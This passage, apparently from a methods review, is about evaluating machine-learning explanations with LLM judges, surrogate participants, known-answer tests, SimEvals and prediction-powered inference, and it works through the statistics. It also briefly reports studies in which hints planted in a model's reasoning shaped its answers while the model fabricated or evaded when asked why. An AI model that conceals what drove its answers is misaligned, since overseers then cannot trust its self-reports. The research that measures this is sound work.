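The researchers also compared the faithfulness ratings with a deletion test for SHAP and LIME. A bigger drop in the model's output should mean a more faithful explanation, but the correlation between the ratings and the test was −0.127, which is weak and in the wrong direction. The correlation with one measure of stability was 0.749.

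The difference between SHAP and LIME could account for all of the second figure. Suppose 50 SHAP explanations are all more stable than 50 LIME explanations and all get higher ratings, but stability and ratings are unrelated within each method. The expected rank correlation over all 100 is then 0.75. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP's higher stability and ratings may explain part of the result. Separate correlations for SHAP and LIME would show how much of the result comes from the difference between the methods.

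Explanations with plots got higher ratings on all eight criteria, including faithfulness, even though plotting the same numbers can make an explanation clearer but not more faithful. Some of this difference may come from DiCE, which had low faithfulness ratings and no plots.

### Personas and other models

The end-user persona gave lower ratings than the others on most criteria. Its average rating for simplicity was 1.84 points below the developer persona's. But the prompt said the end user had no technical background and wanted a clear, simple explanation, so the low ratings may show only that GPT-5.4 followed its instructions. We can't tell from the human study, because the main comparison averaged ratings across all four personas and across all 48 participants. Checking whether the manager persona rates explanations as managers do would require ratings from managers.

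The choice of language model also matters. The researchers also sent the 9,988 prompts without plots to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. On simplicity, the rank correlation was 0.797 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, but 0.090 between GPT-5.4 and Mistral and −0.040 between Claude and Mistral. An evaluator who used Mistral would therefore have ranked the explanations on simplicity in an order almost unrelated to that of either other model. The researchers conclude that the models capture broadly similar patterns, which is fair for faithfulness, where the correlations were between 0.418 and 0.707, but wrong for simplicity.

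### Surrogates in five human studies

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 language models take part in adapted versions of five published human studies. They typically prompted the models to pretend to be a participant or user, and they sampled repeatedly at temperature 1. They then compared the ranking of conditions in the models' results with that in the human results.

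| Study | What the language models did | Conditions | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learned a rule from five examples, then answered 300 questions | 3 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Predicted people's incomes, with or without an AI's advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Engagement | Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Model improvement | Made five attempts to improve a diabetes classifier | 3 | 0.57 |
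| Recourse | Rated their willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The average over all studies and models was 0.65, but the five numbers don't measure the same thing, so the average doesn't show how well language models reproduce human studies. In the recourse study, Kenny and colleagues measured whether the models gave lower willingness ratings to plans that required bigger changes, not whether the models' ratings matched people's ratings of the same plans. People in the original study showed a moderate relation of this kind, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 may be less like people than one with 0.50. Without this study, the average is 0.68.

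The tasks also differed from the originals. The teaching study had taught people about blood alcohol levels, which follow a well-known formula. Language models may have memorised the formula, so the researchers replaced the task with invented data whose features had names like X1 and X2. This complicates the comparison with people, who never did the new task. The reliance study had a second task, classifying biographies by profession, but the models did so well without advice that explanations had little room to help, so the researchers based the main result on the income task.

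### When a ranking survives

Kenny and colleagues argue that surrogates can rank explanations correctly even if their scores are wrong, just as two badly calibrated thermometers can agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Let e(A) be the surrogates' average score for explanation A minus people's average, and let h(A) be people's average. The order of A and B is sure to survive if

|e(A) − e(B)| < |h(A) − h(B)|.

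An error common to both explanations cancels out, so only the difference between their errors matters. That difference has to be smaller than the gap between the human averages.

In the original teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. The gaps between neighbouring scores are 2.2 and 2.4 points. The table applies the condition to two hypothetical surrogates.

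| Condition | People | First surrogate | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 73.6% (error +10) | 71.6% (error +8) |
| Causal | 61.4% | 72.4% (error +11) | 72.4% (error +11) |
| Control | 59.0% | 68.0% (error +9) | 69.0% (error +10) |

Both surrogates overestimate human accuracy by about ten points. The first still ranks the conditions in the same order as the human results, because its overestimates for neighbouring conditions differ by at most two points. The second wrongly ranks causal explanations first, because its overestimates for the top two conditions differ by three points and the human gap is only 2.2 points, or fewer than seven answers on a test of 300 questions.

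The condition is sufficient for the right order but not necessary. If the errors were +14 for counterfactual explanations and +8 for causal ones, the six-point difference would make the surrogate's gap larger than the human gap but leave the order unchanged.

An evaluator who hasn't tested people doesn't know the human gap, but she can estimate it from earlier studies of similar explanations or from a small human pilot. Kenny and colleagues checked 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies and found that more of the 14 models got the order right when the human difference was larger (ρ = 0.54). This is rough evidence because the pairs overlap, but it is consistent with the condition. It also means that surrogates work best for large differences, which a fairly small human study would also detect.

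### Rankings of three conditions

Three conditions can be ranked in only six orders. One of these has a rank correlation of 1 with the human order, two have 0.5, two have −0.5 and one has −1. A random order therefore reaches 0.5 or more half the time, and matches the human order exactly one time in six. A correlation of 0.5 from one model in the teaching, reliance or model improvement study is very weak evidence that the model resembles people.

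The results of many models together are more informative than the result of one. In the teaching study, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, whereas about two would have done so if their orders were random. Chance seems an unlikely explanation, although the models are not 14 independent tests, since they answered the same questions and learned from similar text. In the model improvement study, only five models had correlations that stayed above zero when the researchers resampled their responses. GPT-4o mini matched the human order exactly, while the much more capable Claude 4.8 Opus had a correlation of −0.5, so choosing the strongest model does not guarantee agreement with people.

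In the engagement study, the average human ratings for the six conditions were 5.25, 5.19, 4.97, 4.97, 4.93 and 3.94 on a seven-point scale, so one explanation was clearly worse than the rest. A model that ranked that explanation last and ordered the other five at random would have an average correlation of about 0.43. The actual average was 0.76, well above that, which makes this the most convincing of the five results.

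### What repeated sampling can measure

Responses from 300 people reflect differences in expertise, attention and patience, while 300 responses from a model to the same prompt reflect only the variation in that model's output. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's behavior but doesn't make that behavior any closer to people's.

Kenny and colleagues found that a model's ranking from 100 samples agreed with the same model's ranking from all its data on 93.4% of comparisons, on average, and that 300 samples raised this to 96.7%. A model that consistently reversed the human order would also score well on this measure. Their confidence intervals are also limited, because they treat the human ranking as certain. If the 61.4% and 59.0% results would swap places in a repeat of the teaching study, a surrogate that reverses them may not be wrong.

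They also tested whether small wording changes affected the answers. GPT-5 mini answered 50 teaching questions under each of the three conditions, eight times with the original prompt and eight times after another model had replaced one to five words with near-synonyms. The most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 cases. This suggests that synonyms make little difference, but it is little evidence about the effect of a different persona or task description.

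### Judges that agree with each other

Other researchers compared LLM raters with people and found almost no agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied whether quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, makes self-explanations worse. Forty-eight native English speakers rated explanations from the original and quantized models for trustworthiness and coherence, from 1 to 5. Several language models rated the same explanations.

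People found the original models' explanations more trustworthy and coherent overall. The language models mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement with people was weak or negative and never statistically significant.

Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for written reasons and 0.64 for counterfactuals, so they were responding to much the same qualities. Their agreement also limits how well any judge can do. If 0.64 is the reliability of one person's ratings, a judge that knew the consensus exactly would have a correlation of about √0.64 = 0.8 with a single rater. Averaging over many people reduces noise, so the limit would be much closer to 1 in XAI-Arena, which averages over 48 participants.

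The ranking condition may explain why this result differs so much from XAI-Arena's. Clarity and actionability were far apart in XAI-Arena, so a rater could make large errors and still put them in the right order. Compression changed the explanations only slightly, and for counterfactuals the quality gap was 1.3%. Small differences in the judges' errors would be enough to hide such a gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that when differences are this small, language models rely instead on surface features such as fluency and length. An evaluator usually wants to compare explanations on the same criterion, so this study is closer to the normal use of an LLM rater than the pooled result from XAI-Arena.

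The study is also a warning that a panel of LLM raters can agree and still be wrong, just as human raters can.

### When almost everything passes

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, reached a more favourable conclusion about using models to rate explanations of software bugs. Twelve people with a background in software engineering and three language models (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) marked 24 explanations, all written by GPT-5-mini, as pass or fail on four criteria. The researchers consider the models a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria in the table. The last two columns are calculated from their results, and the models' figures are averages over the three.

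| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by models | Agreement | Expected by chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 91.0% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 78.1% |
| Says what to do next | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| Is brief enough | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 56.7% | 66.7% |

The real agreement is hardly any better than chance on any of the criteria, so Cohen's kappa would be close to zero.

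"Highest possible" is the score of a judge that always agrees with the majority of people. On the first three criteria it equals people's pass rate, which can happen only if at least half of the participants passed every explanation. The study therefore contained no explanation that most people thought had missed the problem, and a program that passed everything would have scored at least as high as all three models on these criteria. The models may be good at detecting bad explanations of bugs, but the test would have needed some explanations with known faults to show it.

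Grok was perfectly consistent on actionability, but only because it passed every explanation in all 12 repeated calls. GPT-5-mini's repeated calls all agreed on only nine of the 24 explanations, so a single call would often have been misleading.

Some of the scores are difficult to reconcile. In the user study, GPT-5-mini judged that its own explanations met about 3.5 of the four criteria on average. In the main experiment, it gave the same kind of explanation an average of 1.36 out of six. The user study covered eight of the 12 bugs, but even if the other four had scored zero, the average should have been above 2.3. The cause may be technical, since the researchers mention that some models returned scores in the required format less reliably than others. An evaluator should read a sample of raw outputs before interpreting a low average.

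Better evidence for the scores comes from having language models try to repair the bugs with the help of the explanations. When the prompt for the explanation included three kinds of evidence, DeepSeek's repairs passed the test 89% of the time with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter, and 50% with no explanation. The scores clearly carried some information, although they may partly reflect that some bugs are easier both to explain and to repair.

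### Faults that people share

Language models learn from human writing, and often from human ratings too, so they can inherit human biases, likely including a preference for longer explanations. Research from September 2026 found that both people and language models rated longer explanations higher. Some of the difference may be deserved, since a longer explanation can contain more information.

Comparing the model's ratings with people's can't reveal a bias they share, and a shared bias even increases their agreement. Suppose the bank writes a long letter that wrongly blames low income and adds advice about budgeting, and a short one that correctly names the postcode. If people and the model both give the long letter 8 and the short one 5, they agree perfectly, but both prefer the unfaithful letter. An evaluator can test for this bias by adding sentences with no new information to a letter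 and having it rated again. If the rating rises, length is affecting it.

Leniency about brevity seems to be more specific to machines. Porbeck and colleagues' models rated 90% of the explanations brief enough, while people rated only 58% brief enough. This fits the finding on length. People may give a long explanation a higher rating for overall quality and still call it too long when asked. The language models seem not to have made the second judgement, perhaps because reading a long text takes them no effort. People also rated brevity the hardest criterion to judge, so their ratings are an uncertain standard here.

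### Order and self-preference

A language model that compares two explanations may favour the one in a particular position, especially when they are similar in quality. Evaluators can correct for this by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model prefers explanation A in 70 of 100 comparisons when A comes first, but in only 40 of 100 when A comes second. An evaluator who always put A first would report a 70% preference for A. The average over both orders is 55%, and the 30-point difference between them is the effect of position. People show order effects too, so Porbeck and colleagues randomised the order of the explanations for each participant.

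XAI-Arena avoids this problem by rating explanations one at a time, but the order of the criteria can still matter. GPT-5.4 gave all eight ratings in one response, always in the same order, so its score for simplicity could have influenced later scores. The model was prompted to judge each criterion independently, but only separate prompts or a shuffled order would show whether it did.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output. A model may also score its own explanations highly because they are better, so a test for self-preference needs at least two models, each rating both its own explanations and the other's. If models A and B both give A's explanations 6 and B's explanations 5, there is no sign of self-preference. If A gives its own 7 and B's 5, while B gives both sets 6, at least one of them is probably favouring itself, and ratings from people or a third model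 can help show which.

GPT-5-mini showed no obvious self-preference in the user study on bugs. It wrote all 24 explanations, yet passed them less often than DeepSeek and Grok did on all four criteria. But it may be a stricter judge, and it did not rate other models' explanations in that study. In the main experiment, each model wrote its own explanations, scored them and used them to repair the bugs, so differences between the models' average scores could reflect better explanations or more generous judging.

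## Combining the judges

People, formulas and language models miss different faults, so an evaluator will often want more than one of them. She can save a lot of money by using the cheap ones first, but only if she knows that they detect the fault she cares about. That suggests the following order:

1. Name the quality that the evaluation should measure.
2. Try every candidate judge, including the people, on known-answer cases, and drop any judge that can't tell right from wrong.
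3. Run the best automatic judge on everything and discard the clear failures.
4. Ask people about the cases where their verdict could change the decision.
5. Report the score for each quality separately.

### Naming the quality

A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone rules it out. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, gave the assets as the reason for the refusal. That is true, but if the family got its assets under the limit, it would be refused again because of the home, much like the loan applicant with a default on record at two credit agencies.

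This case comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), which used 420 refusals under seven systems of rules for computer access and welfare benefits. Because the rules are explicit, a program can check whether any change to the facts that an explanation cites would reverse the decision. Three LLM raters then scored 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on three questions. The table shows how often a rater gave a higher score to an explanation that passed this check than to one that failed it. Guessing would give 0.5.

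| Rater | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

An evaluator who wanted to help rejected applicants would have learned almost nothing by asking any of the raters whether the reasons were true. When asked the right question, two of the raters were nearly as good as the exact computation. Qwen was not, and the evaluator could have discovered this only by checking its ratings against the answer key.

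The wording around a question affects a model's ratings too. On a sample of 700 explanations, GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings scored 0.94 when they followed the question about acting on the advice, but 0.89 when each question had its own prompt. Because a test validates a model together with its prompt, the evaluator should test the exact prompt she intends to use.

Even an exact answer key checks only one property of an explanation. Arunkumar V's computation passes an explanation if some change to the cited facts would work, whether or not the explanation mentions that change. When Arunkumar V asked three models to tell applicants what to change and applied their advice as written, the advice worked for only 59% to 64% of the explanations that had passed.

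### Planting the reason

Most models have no explicit rules to compute from. The evaluator can instead build a model whose reason she knows because she put it there. The bank could do this in five steps:

1. Copy the loan data and add a field with no bearing on credit, such as the branch that received the application. Mark every application from branch 7 as refused.
2. Train a copy of the loan model on this data.
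3. Move applications into and out of branch 7 and run the model again. Keep only the refusals that the move reverses.
4. For each of these, write two letters of the same length and style, one blaming the branch and one blaming low income.
5. Count how often each judge scores the first letter higher.

The third step is easy to skip, but it matters because a model may ignore a planted shortcut or use it only in combination with something else. In either case, the letter marked "correct" is wrong.

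A judge could still pass just by favoring odd reasons. The remedy is to add a second model that really does refuse people for low income, so that the letters that were accurate for the first model are inaccurate for the second, and vice versa. A judge can't pass on both models just by favoring one kind of letter. Zaman and Srivastava used pairs of altered language models in the same way to test faithfulness metrics.

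When a language model reasons before it answers, the evaluator can insert a reason for a particular answer into that reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint that led the model to leave a usual item out of a list, then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. An LLM rater classified each reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. The rater also received the hint, so it could compare the reply with the hint instead of guessing what had happened inside the model.

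Even on this simpler task, raters need to be checked against people. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used a rater to decide whether a model's reasoning contained an admission that a hint had influenced its answer. The open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but the human labels confirmed only 36% of the admissions it reported. For a rater based on GPT-4o, the figures were 87% and 80%. When the thing to be detected is rare, a rater can agree with people on most cases even if most of its detections are wrong.

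An easier check uses cases that lack what the rater is looking for. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to look for sustainability claims in explanations of product recommendations. It found none in the explanations that another model had written without such claims. This rules out one kind of false alarm, but a rater that never found anything would have passed too. The evaluator therefore also needs cases where there is something to find.

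### Corrupting a correct explanation

The opposite approach is to damage an explanation known to be good. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. In each, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by reversing a comparison. Three LLM raters saw the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. They also judged the original steps, which gives the rate of false alarms. The last column is calculated from these figures, assuming that one step in ten is wrong.

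| Rater | Corrupted steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Share of flagged steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 45% |

DeepSeek caught the most errors and would have ranked first in a test with only corrupted steps. But in use, about three quarters of its alarms would be false. The raters did worse when they had to find the faulty step in a whole solution. They named the right step in 56% to 68% of the corrupted solutions and reported an error in 40% to 55% of the correct ones.

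Mittal and Arike also deleted steps. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, the raters gave the solutions an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. The steps were certainly missing, but the size of the raters' error is less clear. The number of points to deduct came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the raters, and some solutions may not need every step.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Mittal and Arike's definition of faithfulness is a more lasting limitation. They call a solution faithful if each step follows from the last and nothing essential is missing. A rater that passes their test can follow an argument but may be unable to tell whether the argument led the explained model to its answer. The bank would still need planted reasons to test for that.

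### Screening before a user study

Once a judge has passed, it can reduce the number of candidates that people have to see. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* introduced SimEvals, a way to do this. The evaluator writes the questions for the planned user study, each with the information that participants would see and the right answer. For each explanation method, she trains a program on some of the questions and tests it on the rest. The program's accuracy indicates how much of the answer someone could work out from that information. Unlike a language model standing in for a participant, the program is not designed to behave like a person.

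The researchers compared the programs with online workers, 20 for each kind of explanation, on two tasks. The first was to say whether a model's output would rise if one input rose. The second was to say whether a model had learned from faulty data. The researchers created the fault by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners in a dataset with the average age. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate effect for each input, so people can read it directly.

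| Explanation | Changed input, programs | Changed input, people | Faulty data, programs | Faulty data, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was clearly best for the first task, SHAP and GAM were clearly best for the second, and the programs predicted both results. Picking the most popular method for both tasks would have been a bad choice for one of them.

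Small differences in the programs' performance did not hold for people. On the first task, the programs did 4.6 points better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did 7.2 points worse. The human difference was not significant, and the researchers advise against drawing conclusions from small gaps between programs.

A low score from a program is more informative than a high one. If the program can't find the answer after 1,000 examples, the explanation probably doesn't contain it in a usable form. But people may still fail when the program succeeds, as the 30-point gap for LIME shows. Screening can also wrongly reject an explanation that would remind an expert of something the program was never taught.

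The programs also helped design the human study. With SHAP explanations of a single data point, they detected the faulty data 63.2% of the time, compared with 84% for ten points and 100% for 1,000. The researchers therefore showed people 1,000 points at once in a scatter plot. No group saw only ten points, so the study can't confirm that showing 1,000 was the right choice, but a participant who saw only one would have had little chance of detecting the faulty data.

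Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, order evaluation in four stages: formulas, SimEvals, people on simplified tasks, and real users on real tasks. They had seen the drawbacks of starting with the last stage in a study with the fraud-detection company Feedzai, where they tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on working fraud analysts. The analysts had to take time out of their ordinary jobs, and none of the three methods improved their decisions.

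*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) later ran SimEvals for the same task and also found no significant difference between the three methods. Its conclusion that SimEvals could have identified better choices for the analysts seems too strong, because neither study found a difference and the human study, with its limited statistical power, could have missed a real one.

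The more recent proposals use language models for screening. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using LLM ratings to identify which explanations and audiences people should examine more closely, but they did not test this. Kenny and colleagues give a five-step workflow: define the comparison, check whether the differences are likely to be large, choose several models, sample until the intervals are narrow enough, and then "optionally pilot shortlisted methods with humans".

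The human pilot seems to belong earlier. If the surrogates score one kind of explanation wrongly, more sampling won't fix the error, and the best method may never reach the shortlist. A small pilot at the start, with two or three very different explanations, would show whether the surrogates rank them correctly. It would also help to include one rejected method, chosen at random, in the human evaluation. If people see only the top three of ten methods, the evaluator can't find out whether the screen rejected a good one.

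### Correcting a program with a sample of human verdicts

Screening requires only a rough ranking, but sometimes the bank needs a figure, such as the share of its letters that people would accept. If it has a program's verdict on every letter but human verdicts on only a few, it can combine them to estimate that figure using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

The following example is invented. A program passes 1,600 of 2,000 letters, or 80%. People also judge 100 of the letters, chosen at random.

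| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Program fails | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 62 + 17 = 79 letters. With these pass rates, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59% of the letters by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.79 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.49.

With only 100 letters, that kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.19, and with 30 it would be about ±0.36. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), several language models reached kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 with a legal expert, which researchers usually call fair agreement, but the confidence intervals on 30 documents showed that these values were unreliable.

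Kappa also hides the direction of the disagreement. The program passed 18 letters that people failed and failed only three that people passed, so it is too lenient by 15 points. The correction subtracts this:

corrected rate = program's rate on all letters − average of (program's verdict − people's verdict) on the shared letters

= 0.80 − (18 − 3)/100 = 0.65.

The corrected rate matches the people's own rate on the 100 letters only because the program passed 80% of both those letters and the 2,000. If it had passed 84% of the 2,000, the corrected rate would be 69%, because the 100 letters would seem slightly worse than the rest.

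The advantage over using the human verdicts alone is a smaller standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. For people alone, it is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the corrected rate. It adds the uncertainty in the program's overall rate to the uncertainty in the correction:

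√(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 + (0.21 − 0.15²) / 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 points.

Here 0.21 is the share of letters on which the two verdicts differ, and 0.15 is the average difference.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator choose how much weight the program gets:

corrected rate = people's rate on the 100 + w × (program's rate on all − program's rate on the 100).

A weight of 1 gives the first version and a weight of 0 ignores the program. The best weight depends on the covariance of the two verdicts, which is 0.62 − 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.10, and on the variance of the program's verdicts, which is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. It is

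w = 0.10 / (0.16 × (1 + 100/2,000)) = 0.60.

The variance of the estimate is then (0.2275 − 0.10² / (0.16 × 1.05)) / 100 = 0.00168, where 0.2275 is 0.65 × 0.35. The standard error is the square root, 4.1 points. To get this from people alone, the bank would need 0.2275 / 0.00168 = 135 human judgements, so the program's 2,000 verdicts are worth about 35 more. (The formulas treat the 100 letters as separate from the 2,000, but counting them among the 2,000 gives the same standard errors to one decimal place.)

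That is a modest gain, and running the program on more letters would hardly improve it, since even unlimited program verdicts would be worth only 38 human ones. A better program would help far more. If the correlation of the verdicts were 0.9 instead of the example's 0.52, the same 100 human judgements would be worth about 440.

The correction is valuable mainly because it prevents a false sense of precision. The program's uncorrected 80% has a standard error of only 0.9 points, so it looks much more exact than the human figure, but it is about 15 points too high.

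*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method by ranking language models on sets of questions with known answers. With the answers to only 5% of the questions, the corrected ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.77 on one set and 0.79 on another. The intervals were wide, from 0.45 to 0.89 on the first set.

The bank also needs a separate correction for each thing it compares. Suppose half the letters come from each of two explanation methods, and the program is too lenient by 25 points for one and by 5 for the other. The average is 15, and subtracting 15 from both would leave the first 10 points too high and the second 10 points too low. If the bank estimates each correction from 100 letters, the difference between the two corrections has a standard error of about √2 × 4.1 = 5.8 points, so the study could easily miss a real five-point difference between the methods.

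### When judges disagree

An evaluator could reserve human effort for the letters on which two automatic judges disagree. Two recent papers describe similar methods, but for comparing language models' answers rather than explanations. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as people in 68% of 39,716 comparisons. The researchers trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree, so that they could use GPT-5.2's choices there. An evaluator could instead use such a classifier to send people the comparisons where it predicts disagreement. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that chooses which pair of models people should compare next and adapts the correction to allow for this choice.

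That adaptation is necessary because most versions of the method assume that the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier results. Disputed cases are not typical, so treating them as a random sample gives a wrong answer. In another invented example, two programs disagree on 300 of 2,000 letters. People judge 150 of the disputed letters and 50 of the other 1,700. They overturn the first program's verdict on 60 of those 150 letters and five of those 50.

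The raw error rate in the sample is 65 out of 200, or 32.5%. But each disputed letter in the sample represents two letters in the whole set and each agreed letter represents 34, so the estimated error rate for the whole set is (60 × 2 + 5 × 34) / 2,000 = 14.5%. Some of the human effort should go to agreed letters, because the 300 disputed letters contain about 120 of the program's errors and the 1,700 agreed ones contain about 170. An evaluator who checked only the disputed letters would miss more than half of the errors.

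Adding more language models to the panel may not reveal those shared errors. The LLM judges of legal reasoning in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) were consistent with one another but not with the human annotators. The same was true of the raters of quantized models' explanations.

A dispute also doesn't always mean one side is wrong. If the "low income" letter fails a deletion test but convinces loan officers, both results are right, and together they show that the letter is the most dangerous kind, convincing but wrong about the model's reasons. People should settle a dispute only when both judges were assessing the same thing, and they need evidence to do it. Porbeck and colleagues gave their participants a short description of each bug's real cause before asking them to judge explanations of it. For the bank, the equivalent would be a record of how the loan model's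 output changed when someone changed the postcode.

### Errors that no correction removes

Prediction-powered inference adjusts the program's estimate to match human ratings, including the human bias in them. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) found that people and language models differed significantly when rating how satisfying, complete and useful the same explanations were. The correction could remove such differences on average, but the corrected estimate would still be wrong if the human ratings were.

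In the example of the 2,000 letters, suppose the bank runs the loan model again for the 62 letters that both judges passed and finds that 12 of them give income as the reason for refusals that the postcode caused. If people were right about all the other letters, only 53 of the 100 deserved to pass, but the correction gave 65%. The 12 letters also raised the kappa, because they counted as agreement. More human verdicts of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

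The correction also applies only to the average. Of the 1,600 letters that the program passed, people would reject about 360, but the calculation does not identify which ones. A bank that plans to send the letters has to examine them individually or improve the program.

### Methods that learn to please a judge

A judge may become unreliable once people design explanations to score well with it. Herman predicted this for human judges, whose shared preferences would gradually shape the methods that researchers publish and copy. The argument applies equally to a formula or a language model, and automatic judges may make the problem worse because a developer can consult them thousands of times a day.

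A simple model shows how it happens. Suppose that a judge's score is the sum of an explanation's real quality and a quirk of the judge, such as a liking for length, and that the two vary independently in the familiar bell-shaped way. If a developer tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, the share of its lead that reflects real quality is, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of quirk).

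If the variance of quality equals the variance of the quirk, half of the lead comes from better quality. As developers fix the obvious faults, the remaining versions differ less in quality but can still differ just as much in length. When the variance of quality has fallen to a ninth of the variance of the quirk, only a tenth of the lead comes from better quality. The scores keep rising, but nearly all of the rise comes from appealing to the judge's quirk.

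An old correction won't account for letters that have since been fitted to the program. If the bank rewrites its letters until the program passes 92% of them and then subtracts the previous 15 points, it will report 77%. People may still accept only 65%, which would make the program too lenient by 27 points. The bank therefore needs a new human sample after every round of changes. It should also keep one judge and some cases with known answers hidden from the developers. If the program's scores rise and the hidden judge's scores don't, the developers have probably been fitting the letters to the program.

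### Keeping the scores apart

The bank can't tell what to fix from an average of several judges' scores. Suppose the "low income" letter gets 1 out of 10 for faithfulness and 9 for clarity, and a letter that correctly names the postcode in statistical jargon gets 9 for faithfulness and 1 for clarity. Both average 5, but the bank needs to change the reason given in the first letter and make the wording of the second clearer.

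In Herman's two-step remedy, a formula checks the description and people judge the version altered for readers, which produces separate scores. The evaluator should run the formula again after the alteration, because simplifying a description usually makes it less accurate. If a set of rules matches 97% of the loan model's decisions and the simplified version matches 88%, the bank can decide whether the gain in clarity is worth the nine-point drop in accuracy, which it couldn't do from a combined score.

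Evaluators should report each score with the judge's hit rate and false alarm rate on the known-answer cases, the number of human verdicts, and how they chose the cases for people to judge. They should report opinions separately from performance, even when both come from the same people. Chen and Talwalkar asked participants to match documents, as a stand-in for matching scientific papers to reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident, and most called the highlights helpful, but their decisions were significantly worse than those of people who saw only the model's score.
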